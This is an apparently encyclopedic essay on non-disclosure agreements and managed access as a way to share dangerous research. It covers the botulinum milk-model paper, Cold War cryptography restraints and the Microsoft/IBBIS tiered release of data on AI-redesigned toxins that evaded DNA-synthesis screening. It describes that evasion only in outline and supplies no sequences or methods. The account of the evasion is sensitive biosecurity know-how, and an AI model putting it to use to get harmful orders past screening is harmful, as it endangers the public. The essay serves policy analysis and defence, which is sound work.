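# Non-disclosure agreements as a condition of access to dangerous research

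## Why researchers withhold details and ask readers to sign

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the recipient of specified information promises not to reveal it. Companies have long used NDAs to protect trade secrets. In a few fields, researchers now use them to share findings that could help someone cause serious harm. They publish a reduced account and leave the details with a custodian, a body that holds them and decides who receives them. The custodian shares the details only with signatories, the people or institutions that have signed the NDA.

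In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had approved a paper by two researchers, Wein and Liu, that presented a mathematical model of an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. Dairies and health officials needed to know where the supply was open to contamination so they could protect it, but a poisoner could use the same information. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), reporters already had the proofs when a letter from a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services led the journal to delay the paper. After representatives of the journal and the Academy met government officials to hear their concerns, the Academy's council chose to print the article as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts. Twenty years later, a team led by Microsoft faced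 a similar choice over a flaw in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

The milk study was dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. The term once referred to work with both civilian and military applications, such as nuclear physics, and biologists adopted it in the early 2000s. Almost any biology could qualify, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel founded in 2005, defined a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", for results that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Federal oversight relied on that class until July 2026. The government then adopted a broader test based on the outcomes an experiment could produce, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain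 International Projects* (2026).

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) apply it to research whose danger lies in the knowledge it yields, apart from any germ or equipment. The milk model is a good example, because Wein and Liu needed no laboratory to produce it. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, the American microbiologists Imperiale and Relman (2017) point out that such modelling typically happens outside the settings that biosafety and biosecurity reviewers watch.

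Responsible disclosure means telling the people who can reduce a danger before anyone else, and deciding what the public learns and when. It does not specify how much to withhold or from whom.

### Five ways to handle a dangerous result

| Method | Who decides | Whom it binds | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Authors and editors | Nobody | No restriction exists |
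| Redaction | Authors, sometimes at the urging of editors or officials | Those who hold the missing part; readers have promised nothing | When the holders release the rest or someone else discovers it |
| Embargo | Whoever shares the information early, with the recipients' consent | Recipients who agreed to wait | On a stated date or event |
| Managed access under an agreement | The custodian | Signatories | When the agreement's term runs out or the custodian releases the material |
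| State classification | The government | Everyone with access, under penalty of law | When the government declassifies |

The methods can be used one after another. The milk paper spent some weeks under an embargo, which the journal extended for the government's benefit, and was then published in full.

Redaction is the easiest restriction to impose because readers don't have to do anything. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic information because there was no known antidote. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block the toxin, which removed the original reason for withholding the information. Redaction also hides details from every reader, including those working on a remedy. An embargo avoids this by letting selected people see everything early, but it suits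 only a danger with a foreseeable end, such as a fault that a manufacturer can repair by a known date.

Managed access is for dangers with no such date. The custodian checks applicants, sets conditions and gives the full material to those who accept them. It is the most demanding of the five to run, because someone has to keep checking applicants for as long as the material stays dangerous.

Classification already has its own officials and penalties, but it fits biology poorly. Imperiale and Relman note that most American agencies that fund the life sciences do not support classified work. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* observed that the publications then causing alarm fell outside the areas the government had traditionally classified or put under export control.

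### Why the United States neglected the middle options

American scientists encountered restrictions short of classification early on in cryptography. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that in 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might expose their authors to prosecution under arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the agency's director later denied any attempt to suppress research. The symposium went ahead. The following year the Patent Office forbade George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to disclose the principles of his own encryption device to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not tell him the reason for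 the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

The quarrel led to a voluntary restraint agreement, a promise people make without legal compulsion to limit what they publish or pass on. An NDA is the contractual form of such a promise. A nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel proposed that the agency invite authors to send it their cryptography manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change it wanted. A dissatisfied author could turn to a five-member review committee, and no author or publisher had to take part or comply.

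By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns over two, resolving both cases with the authors. Both sides were still uneasy. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent warning that a voluntary system could become the first step to a compulsory one. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure. That looks harsh given Wallerstein's figures, though he counted only papers that authors chose to submit.

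Meanwhile a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was studying whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. Its findings, published by the National Academies as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), became known as the Corson report. The panel observed that besides classifying research, the government could limit its spread through export controls, clauses in research contracts and voluntary agreements with researchers. The panel wanted the vast majority of university research to be free of all these restrictions. It accepted classification in rare cases, and described a few "grey areas" where some limit short of classification might be right.

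To fall into a grey area, a technology had to meet four criteria at once:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short interval between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

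Part of microelectronics qualified. The panel's example from biology, research on monoclonal antibodies, did not qualify because the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance.

The National Academies panel recommended that the government and the universities it funded sign written agreements covering research in the grey areas. These could at most keep nationals of designated countries out of a project and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. The university could still publish if the agency objected. Imperiale and Relman later credited the panel with the idea that researchers should voluntarily limit circulation, which overstates its support for self-restraint. The panel called the cryptographers' voluntary system "unlikely to be applicable to other research areas", though it would have considered the system where the right conditions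 existed. Wallerstein's appendix to the report explains the doubt. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together as colleagues. They produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government agency was able to judge the work.

Three years later federal policy dropped even this narrow middle ground. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It said that "fundamental research", defined as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required control, the government was to use classification, and the funding agency had to decide whether to classify the research before awarding the money. Agencies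 could impose no other restriction on unclassified work "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The White House cited the Corson panel's finding that universities had leaked little, but it made no provision for the panel's grey areas.

The research community "fought hard for this policy", according to a comment in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. Its appeal seems understandable after the episodes of 1977 and 1978, since it meant that funders should not edit papers from unclassified projects. The rule was less clear than it looked, because a contemporary critique, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, identified a loophole in the directive's closing words. The George W. Bush administration nevertheless reaffirmed the policy after the attacks of September 2001.

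Directive 189 constrains agencies but has never stopped scientists from choosing to withhold information, as the Californians did in 2013. The middle options were therefore always lawful, but no institution was responsible for running them, so each author with a worrying result had to improvise.

### The case for managing the grey area

Imperiale and Relman, writing for the same National Academies committee that recounted the milk affair, wanted such cases to be handled without improvising. They argued that laboratory equipment had become cheap and preprint servers made results available worldwide without peer review, at a time when more small groups were willing to attack civilians. They also thought that the directive's central category, fundamental research, had become less distinct. Universities now do a great deal of fundamental research with products in mind, and they already manage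 information to secure patents. The word "ordinarily" in the definition describes a norm, which can change. They did not think classification would work for findings from open, multinational and non-governmental research.

These researchers would first prefer that funders stop some risky experiments before they begin. Controlling information is for the cases this doesn't prevent, which are unexpected results, work that no funder reviewed, and projects that went ahead because the near-term benefits greatly outweighed the foreseeable risks.

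They sketch an institution for these, in which a group of respected scientists, policy and security specialists and members of the public would decide which results need control. The government should probably not hold the material, because scientists, especially those abroad, might distrust it. Scientific societies or the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national academies, could have a role instead. Access would go to officials responsible for health, agriculture, the environment and security, and to scientists who could use the information to increase its benefits or reduce its risks. Applications should be easy to make and quick to decide.

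Imperiale and Relman's sketch is least detailed on the instrument that would bind recipients, the part that matters most for an NDA. They say only that the government's rules for sensitive but unclassified information may help, and they call for further thought. They also expect every member of the deciding group to need a national security clearance, which would give the government a veto over who sits on a body meant to earn the trust of foreign scientists.

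Philip Campbell of *Nature* had told the committee in 2016 why his journal rejected such arrangements. Its editors decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, they would not redact key findings or send them to selected recipients. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the readers and by what criteria, and how anything could stay confidential once it reached a university. He added that missing methods prevent other scientists from checking a result, and that uncertainty over publication and credit may put young researchers off the field. Imperiale and Relman have at least a provisional answer to his questions about who would hold the data and how readers would be chosen. They answer his question about confidentiality only by saying that delay is better than immediate release.

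### Three objections

Some critics hold that dangerous results are too rare to need a system, and the counts support them. The federal biosecurity board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, including the two bird flu papers that caused an international dispute. Campbell reported that six papers at *Nature* needed a technical assessment in 2015 and 2016, and the journal rejected none of them on grounds of risk. Imperiale and Relman reply that the numbers will rise, though they offer no figures, and that a single misuse could do enormous damage and provoke rash regulation. The National Academies committee found that some people take the low count to mean there is no significant problem, while others take it to mean the problem is going undetected, and journals do not collect the data needed to tell which is right.

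The argument from severity is stronger because it holds even if cases are rare. Rarity is a reason to avoid a large permanent system, but it doesn't justify improvising. In 2005 the biosecurity board approved a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and suggested changes to the text, but *Science* published it without them. A small body with agreed rules could have decided beforehand whether such advice had any force.

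Other critics correctly say that nobody is known to have misused the controversial papers. Imperiale and Relman call this a logical fallacy and compare it to a claim, made in 2000, that hijackers would never fly an airliner into a building because none had. They are right that a clean record proves nothing about the future, but it is still evidence, and an analogy chosen with hindsight doesn't change that. The Corson panel asked for cases in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss of technology. It was shown no documented example, but added that this did not imply any lack of Soviet intent.

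At least one terrorist group has read scientific journals with the intent to cause harm. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and how the group used the open literature to set up a rudimentary laboratory. The planned large-scale attack never happened. The episode gives only limited support to managed access, however, because a scheme that restricts a handful of exceptional new results would have left the older literature available.

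The most serious objection is that nobody can control information any more. Imperiale and Relman concede that absolute control is impossible, so they prefer the word "management". They say barriers may discourage some people and slow others down, and that either would be a gain. The 1982 National Academies panel had already described the limits of this position. It found that even closely guarded secrets inevitably leak, and that others will in time make the same discovery. It judged that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, since proof that a thing can be done lets rivals start work with confidence. A redacted paper that announces its result still gives them that proof.

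Yet the same panel thought that practical know-how, the "recipe" for making something work, deserved protection in fast-moving fields, because the underlying science has little practical use without it. This supports Imperiale and Relman's argument when the withheld part is a method that an outsider would struggle to reconstruct, but much less when the finding alone is enough to act on or the researchers have already posted everything on a preprint server.

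Even a successful delay helps only if someone uses the time. Participants at the committee's 2017 workshop made this point against Imperiale, arguing for more attention to regulatory and technical remedies and less to keeping information secret without acting against the threat. The people who build those remedies need the same details an attacker would want. Redaction withholds the details from both groups, whereas a custodian can give them only to defenders if it can tell which applicants are defenders and which are attackers.

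## How applicants are checked and admitted

Microsoft's team published its paper on DNA screening in *Science* in October 2025 without some of the data and code. Readers who want the missing material have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva that the team chose to tell defenders from attackers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, IBBIS launched only in 2024, and it offers free software for screening DNA orders.

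### Why the authors needed a custodian

Companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence, and their software generally looks for similarity to sequences found in nature. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign the toxin ricin so that the software no longer recognised it. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), ran more than 75,000 variants of 72 toxins and viral proteins through four screening tools. The providers of three tools deployed patches, but about 3% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to work still got through. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, as MIT's student newspaper,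 The Tech, pointed out in *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

Repairing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the screening companies patched the original flaw within a week or two and that the team wrote its paper within a month. Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The team spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include in the public version.

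The team had asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts for advice, and the advice conflicted. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, said that one camp thought scientists should never share such information because the possible consequences in biology are so catastrophic, and the other thought nobody could build defences without it. The team's preprint of December 2024 was more cautious than the paper in *Science*, which restored much of what the preprint had left out. Even the preprint had won over some scientists who thought earlier warnings about AI and biology had too little data.

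The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. In the podcast, Horvitz says only that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the authors had withheld. Either way, the paper faced Philip Campbell's objection that nobody can check a result without the methods. Horvitz told The Tech that the objection didn't surprise him, since the team wanted to keep the wrong people from replicating the work.

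The authors then proposed that a committee indefinitely review requests for the missing material, and worked out the details with IBBIS. The editors accepted the proposal. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, published with the paper, that to the team's knowledge no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before.

### From request to release

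Before anyone could apply, the authors had to decide which material needed protection. Alexanian says they asked what a malicious person could do with each item, and whether publishing it would add to the risk already posed by public tools. This comparison let them put more into the open paper. They divided the rest into three tiers:

- the redesigned protein sequences, which would save someone the trouble of setting up the tools;
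- the sequences together with the screening results, which reveal the ones that the software failed to flag;
- the code, which would let someone produce new variants without building the pipeline.

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request against the conditions for the tier that holds the material. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, includes a case study of an unnamed "small, international organization". Its holdings match those of IBBIS so closely that it is almost certainly the same body. At the time of the interview, the organization planned to vary access according to whether it had verified the applicant's identity, whether it had verified some affiliation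 with the life sciences, and whether the applicant had given a reasonable explanation for the request.

Alexanian describes a presumption in favour of the applicant. The designers borrowed from how DNA companies screen customers and concentrated on what should rule a person out. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data and a recognisable institution, "or some good explanation" for not having one. She said that meeting these requirements shouldn't be too hard. Horvitz's article describes a stricter standard, in which the committee ensures that only legitimate scientists doing relevant research get in. The two standards agree about a professor of virology, but they could lead to different decisions about a programmer with a good idea and no scientific post, because Alexanian's favours admission when there is doubt and Horvitz's favours refusal.

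IBBIS sends rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if the reasons seem wrong. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement, which includes non-disclosure terms and varies with the material requested. IBBIS then releases the data or code.

Neither Horvitz nor Alexanian gives the agreement's wording, the number of requests and refusals, or the names of the committee's members. A search found no public copy of the agreement and no figures. The only appeal Alexanian describes goes back to IBBIS.

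The scheme also has to outlast the people who set it up. Horvitz lists three provisions for this:

- **Declassification.** IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides.
- **Succession.** If IBBIS cannot continue, trusted organisations take over the material.
- **Endowment.** The team gave IBBIS a fund to pay for storage and for the running of the programme in perpetuity, on the model of a Stanford study of AI that has money to continue for as long as the university exists.

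The endowment addresses the difficulty of funding managed access. The organisation in Carter and Butchello's case study named resources as a key challenge, because it would need staff time for every applicant and lawyers to draft the agreements. A custodian that depends on short-term grants might lose the staff who check applicants while it still holds the dangerous files.

Declassification is harder to plan, and Horvitz doesn't say in his article who decides that a risk has subsided or by what test. Better screening could make the withheld sequences harmless. Newer public tools could also produce something worse, in which case secrecy would achieve nothing even though the danger had grown. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author, said in the podcast that the tools used in the study were already two years old and that he wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six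 months. The team was still studying the defences' weaknesses in July 2026, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

### What counts as a legitimate user

Carter and Butchello tried to write criteria that other custodians could use. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity specialists, and circulated a draft before a workshop in September 2025. Their framework divides AI tools trained on biological data into four risk levels, from a model that predicts whether proteins will interact (level 1) to a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results (level 4).

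Applicants face more checks as the risk rises. The checks also depend on whether the user receives the whole tool or only sends queries to a copy the developer hosts. Hosted access needs lighter checks because the developer can watch for odd patterns of use and refuse a request, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model.

| Required status | Checks added | Highest risk level for the full tool | Highest risk level for hosted access |
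|---|---|---|---|
| Any user | None | 1 | 2 |
| Identifiable, legitimate user | Working email address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with a reason for access | Call or identity document; some link to the scientific community, such as publications; training, if a course exists | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with a specific project | Project plans, supported by evidence such as grant papers, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the work | 4 | 4 |

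Carter and Butchello offer these checks as examples for custodians to adapt, and acknowledge that the decisions will rest on good-faith judgment. Even their strictest checks fall short of those at DNA companies, which often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello accept less because a file cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes what it describes.

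Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) start from the data instead. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by what an AI model could learn from it:

- **Level 0** covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- **Level 1** covers the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. It calls for managed access.
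- **Level 2** covers traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Users need accredited identities.
- **Level 3** covers traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses likely to infect humans. The custodian approves each use.
- **Level 4** covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms. The entry for access control at this level is "pre-screening".

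The proposal is based on experiments in which developers left viral data out of training. This made the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 worse at tasks involving viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that proves generally true, the line between level 1 and the levels above it would have to move.

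They say much less than Carter and Butchello about what an applicant must prove, and rely more on keeping the data where the custodian can see it. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secured computer system where they can bring in their own code but take out only results that have been checked. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and policymakers would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak.

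### One application under three sets of rules

Suppose a programmer in Kampala, who left a university post two years ago, is writing a free screening program for small DNA suppliers. She asks IBBIS for the redesigned sequences and the screening results to check whether her program catches the variants that other programs missed.

Her purpose is close to an intended one, since Alexanian mentions people building more robust screening systems among those who should have access. The difficulty is that she has no employer. She can explain this, and the committee can accept her explanation, but Alexanian and Horvitz don't say what makes an explanation good. If the committee is satisfied, she signs the agreement for that tier; otherwise, she receives reasons and can answer them.

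Carter and Butchello's criteria were written for AI tools, so they apply to her dataset only by analogy. Their list of misuse scenarios includes altering known toxins and evading DNA screening, which points to level 3 or 4, though the absence of laboratory tests points lower. At level 3 she has a good chance, because she can show an identity document and her old publications and describe her work on a call. At level 4 the custodian would also want to verify her project, and the suggested evidence is a grant, an institution's support or a colleague there who knows the plans. She has none of these, so whether she gets the data depends more on the level someone assigns to it than on anything about her.

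Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, an applicant could download most of the material from the Microsoft study without giving a name. Every restricted data type on Bloomfield and colleagues' list concerns viruses, and all other data falls under level 0, which is unrestricted. Of the 72 proteins in the study, 62 are toxins, so their variants would fall under level 0. The other ten are viral, and their variants might fall under level 1, with managed access and a log of what the applicant did.

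This result is reasonable for a system meant to stop AI models from learning to design pandemic viruses, because toxins do not spread from person to person. It would be a poor result for the Microsoft data, where the danger is that someone could use the sequences directly, without training a model on them. A custodian would need to add a category for information that helps people get past a safeguard before using the data levels as a general test of what to withhold.

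### Researchers without a recognised institution

Carter and Butchello largely accept the complaint that checks on affiliation exclude independent researchers and those in poorer countries. They write that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards users at established, well-resourced institutions and against those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of an automated check.

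The IBBIS scheme does not shut out the programmer in Kampala, because it has a committee and a rule that allows for explanations. But she has to persuade that committee, while an applicant with a university email address passes the affiliation test just by entering it. Figures on how many unaffiliated people have applied, and how many have been admitted, would show whether the exception works.

A mistaken refusal would also harm her more than it would harm a large laboratory. The case for restricting the sequences is that they save people the work of setting up public tools and generating variants themselves. A well-equipped group that IBBIS turned away could do that work, as could a well-equipped attacker, but someone with little computing power would have to give up.

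Some proposals would give more weight to an applicant's affiliation. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, suggest that research institutions should vet and vouch for their own researchers, much as banks have to know their customers. A university can judge a scientist's character and plans better than a committee in Geneva can, and it has a reputation to lose. But a system that relied on this would exclude the programmer, who has no institution to vouch for them.

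Custodians can weigh an applicant's affiliation and purpose separately, as existing databases show. GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus genomes, requires an institutional email address, but its access agreement contains no statement about the purpose of the research, according to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of patient records, examines the applicant, the funder and the research plan. The American health study All of Us has stricter requirements for more sensitive data, as Judd (2026) describes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*. Anyone who accepts the terms online can see aggregate data, but access to individual records requires a verified affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement.

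For defensive work on DNA screening, purpose is the more useful test. The programmer has no employer to name, but she can submit a working program, which would be harder for an impostor to fake than a paragraph about research aims. The custodian could also avoid much of the problem by running her program on its own computers and telling her what proportion of the variants it caught, so that she never needs to receive the sequences. Carter and Butchello's framework already allows lighter checks for hosted access, and Bloomfield and colleagues' trusted research environments work on a similar principle. The drawback is the cost of building and maintaining the system.

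Hosting would not help people who are afraid to identify themselves to anyone. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might hesitate to give their details because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

### To whom the committee answers

The other complaint is that a private committee decides who may read part of the scientific record and answers to nobody. The people involved do have close ties. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Alexanian, the custodian's technical lead, as a contributor to the study whose data the custodian holds. The study's authors also provided the endowment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative announced in *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* (2022) that it was working to establish the new body, and four years later it published the framework that cites the IBBIS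 scheme as an example.

This arrangement is understandable, because few people know enough about DNA screening to judge these requests, and the authors know the material best. The conflict of interest becomes serious if an applicant wants the data to challenge the study, for instance by arguing that the patched tools miss far more than 3% of the dangerous variants. The applicant would then need permission from an organisation with a stake in the result.

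IBBIS promises to give reasons for a refusal, but many custodians of restricted data apparently do not. A small survey reported in *Transparency of Access Conditions* found that custodians often evaluate requests ad hoc and by email, and rarely specify their criteria when researchers deposit the data. Reasons help an applicant correct a misunderstanding, but they help less if the committee understood the request and judged it badly, because the same organisation considers the reply.

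A government custodian would at least answer to a legislature. Judd, a policy fellow at a research consortium, wants Congress to fund a trial in which the Department of Energy's national laboratories would manage access to federal biological data. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at such laboratories, who were confident that the laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and staff for the work. Others worried that foreign researchers would find it hard to use a platform run by the American government. Imperiale and Relman preferred a scientific body for the same reason.

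The record of public committees is not reassuring either. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, committees of agency employees decide who may use human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals and attempts to block disfavoured research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. IBBIS may well explain its decisions to applicants better than a federal agency does.

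Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly conclude that procedure matters as well as ownership. They want clear rules that leave little to local judgment, a guaranteed deadline for each decision, and an appeal to a neutral arbiter who neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. They would have Congress create a Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, but a nonprofit could adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for a law. Deadlines are possible. Biohub tells scientists who fill in its *Request for Research Access*, a form for using restricted keywords or sequences on a biology platform, that a review may take up to 30 days.

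IBBIS could go further by publishing its agreement and an annual count of requests, refusals and reversals, which would give an attacker no useful information about toxins. It could also name an outside reviewer for disputed refusals. The reviewer might need to see the restricted material, but one more trusted reader would add little risk. The endowment makes these voluntary steps more important, because no donor can demand figures before renewing a grant. *Science* could have made an annual report a condition of publication.

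Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and said that IBBIS was already talking to other holders of hazardous information about using a similar process. Those holders have few precedents to copy. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how AI models should refuse dangerous biology questions, notes that other fields verify users through their institutions but that nobody has systematically deployed such checks for AI biosecurity. Until IBBIS publishes its figures, anyone who adopts its procedure won't know how often it turns away the people it was meant to admit.

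## What the signatory promises and how it is enforced

There is no public copy of the IBBIS agreement, but a published agreement for medical records is a useful guide to what signatories promise. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the American defence and veterans' departments hold two databases on brain injuries and other trauma. Researchers get access by signing a data use agreement, a contract that limits what a recipient may do with data. The March 2026 version, NIH's *Data Access Request* (2026), protects patients' privacy. An agreement on redesigned toxins would protect the public instead, but would need most of the same clauses. The last column of this table suggests how those clauses might change.

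| Clause | NIH's terms | Changes for a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted material | All data from the two databases | A list of the files and conclusions that must stay secret |
| Permitted use | One described project, with a new application for any further research question | A ban on making what the files describe, unless the custodian agrees |
| Storage | A federal security standard, or an international one for users abroad; no exposure to the internet | No uploading to outside AI services; for the worst material, no download |
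| Onward sharing | Only with people named in the application; collaborators elsewhere apply separately | None |
| Publication | Prompt publication of results, with notice to the custodian | A check for restricted details before publication |
| Duration | One year, renewable; users destroy their copies when the project closes | A separate end date for the duty of secrecy |
| Breach | Notice within 24 hours and a written report within three business days; NIH may cut off all access | The signatory's consent to a court order against further release |
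| Governing law | None named | A named country's law and courts |

NIH can define restricted material by where it came from, because the danger lies in the records. A dangerous finding is harder to define. Someone who studies the withheld screening results may notice that a certain kind of change to a protein usually escapes detection. They can publish that lesson if the agreement covers only the files, but they can hardly discuss DNA screening again if it covers everything they learned. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) chose the broad version for its employee Frank Snepp. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), he promised in 1968 not to publish "any information or material relating to the Agency", secret or not, without its approval. A custodian of scientific findings would do better to list the restricted conclusions as well as the files.

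The institution holding the research can also give each signatory only what their project needs. The Fragile Families Study, which has followed almost 4,900 American children from birth, tailors its most sensitive files to each project. A researcher studying neighbourhoods receives no genetic data, and a geneticist receives no neighbourhood data (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, 2018). Similarly, someone testing a screening program might need the redesigned sequences but not the code that produced them.

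Both custodians also want a signature from someone with more to lose than the person doing the work. NIH accepts applications only from permanent senior researchers, and an official who can bind the institution must also sign. A student applying to the Fragile Families Study needs a faculty mentor, who is responsible if the student breaks the agreement. These rules make the promise easier to enforce, but they would exclude the programmer in Kampala.

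NIH's publication clause would be the riskiest to copy. NIH wants results published quickly and doesn't review them first, which makes sense for statistics about groups of patients. But a paper on toxins that evade screening could reveal the restricted details in its methods section. Snepp's agreement went to the other extreme by requiring approval for everything he wrote about the CIA for the rest of his life.

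A custodian could limit its review to checking for restricted details and let the author publish if it didn't object by a deadline. The Corson panel's 60 days would be reasonable. If the two sides disagreed, the custodian should have to persuade a court. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly assumed that if Snepp had submitted his book to the CIA and they had failed to agree on cuts, the agency would have had the burden of seeking an order against the book. Such limits matter even more when the custodian, like IBBIS, has a stake in the original study.

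Under NIH's terms, most of the duties last until the user destroys the data. A scientist who deletes a file still remembers what it showed, so the duration clause needs to set a separate end date for the duty of secrecy.

### What the signatory already knew

Commercial NDAs usually exempt information that is public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient later discovers independently. NIH's agreement has no such exceptions, and they are hardly necessary because nobody can independently discover what is in a stranger's medical record. But a competent group could repeat the Microsoft team's work with public tools. If an NDA covering that work had no exceptions, a scientist who signed it might lose the right to publish their own work, so the people closest to the problem would have the most reason to refuse.

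The exception for prior knowledge is the simplest to apply if the signatory can prove what they already knew. Before opening the files, they could leave a sealed and dated account of their own research with a lawyer or a university office. If a dispute arose, a reviewer could open the account and compare it with the files. The custodian would not need to see every applicant's unpublished work.

The exception for public information depends on who made it public. When Snepp left the CIA in 1976, he signed a second agreement covering information about intelligence that had "not been made public by CIA". Under that wording, signatories remain bound if someone else leaks the information. This restriction has a purpose even when anyone can read the material. A known signatory who discusses a leaked file may confirm that it is genuine, which would be very useful to someone deciding whether to spend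 months on it. An agreement could let signatories discuss anything that is public while forbidding them to authenticate a leak.

The agreement also needs a test of what counts as public. The California Legislature wrote a usable one into SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law doesn't count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the same information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". Under this test, a custodian can't claim that public information is still secret because its wording differs slightly. The test works less well for collections, such as withheld code whose every step may appear in some paper, because the assembled code saves an attacker the work of finding and joining the steps. The exception for public information should therefore cover each public fact but not the compilation.

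### Silence until the recipient would have known anyway

Independent discovery is the hardest exception to write, because a person who has been told a secret can no longer show what they would have found without it. A debate among researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, produced an unusually exact proposal. The debate began with the online post *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, which uses "exfohazard" to mean information that is safe for individuals to know but dangerous once widely known.

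Alignment researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous. If everyone passes on the secrets they consider harmless, some dangerous ones will get out. If people expect this, they will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't share their views. The post therefore recommends keeping quiet about whatever the person confiding in you considers dangerous, even if you think they are wrong.

Taken literally, this would let a stranger silence people about birds by declaring birds an exfohazard, so the post makes an exception for anyone who already knew the information or whose own research later led them to it. One commenter wanted to replace this yes-or-no test with a matter of degree, so that someone who would have made the discovery a week later has to stay silent for only a week. Another comment stated the general rule: if you would not have known X before time *t* without being told, you must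 not tell anyone X before *t*.

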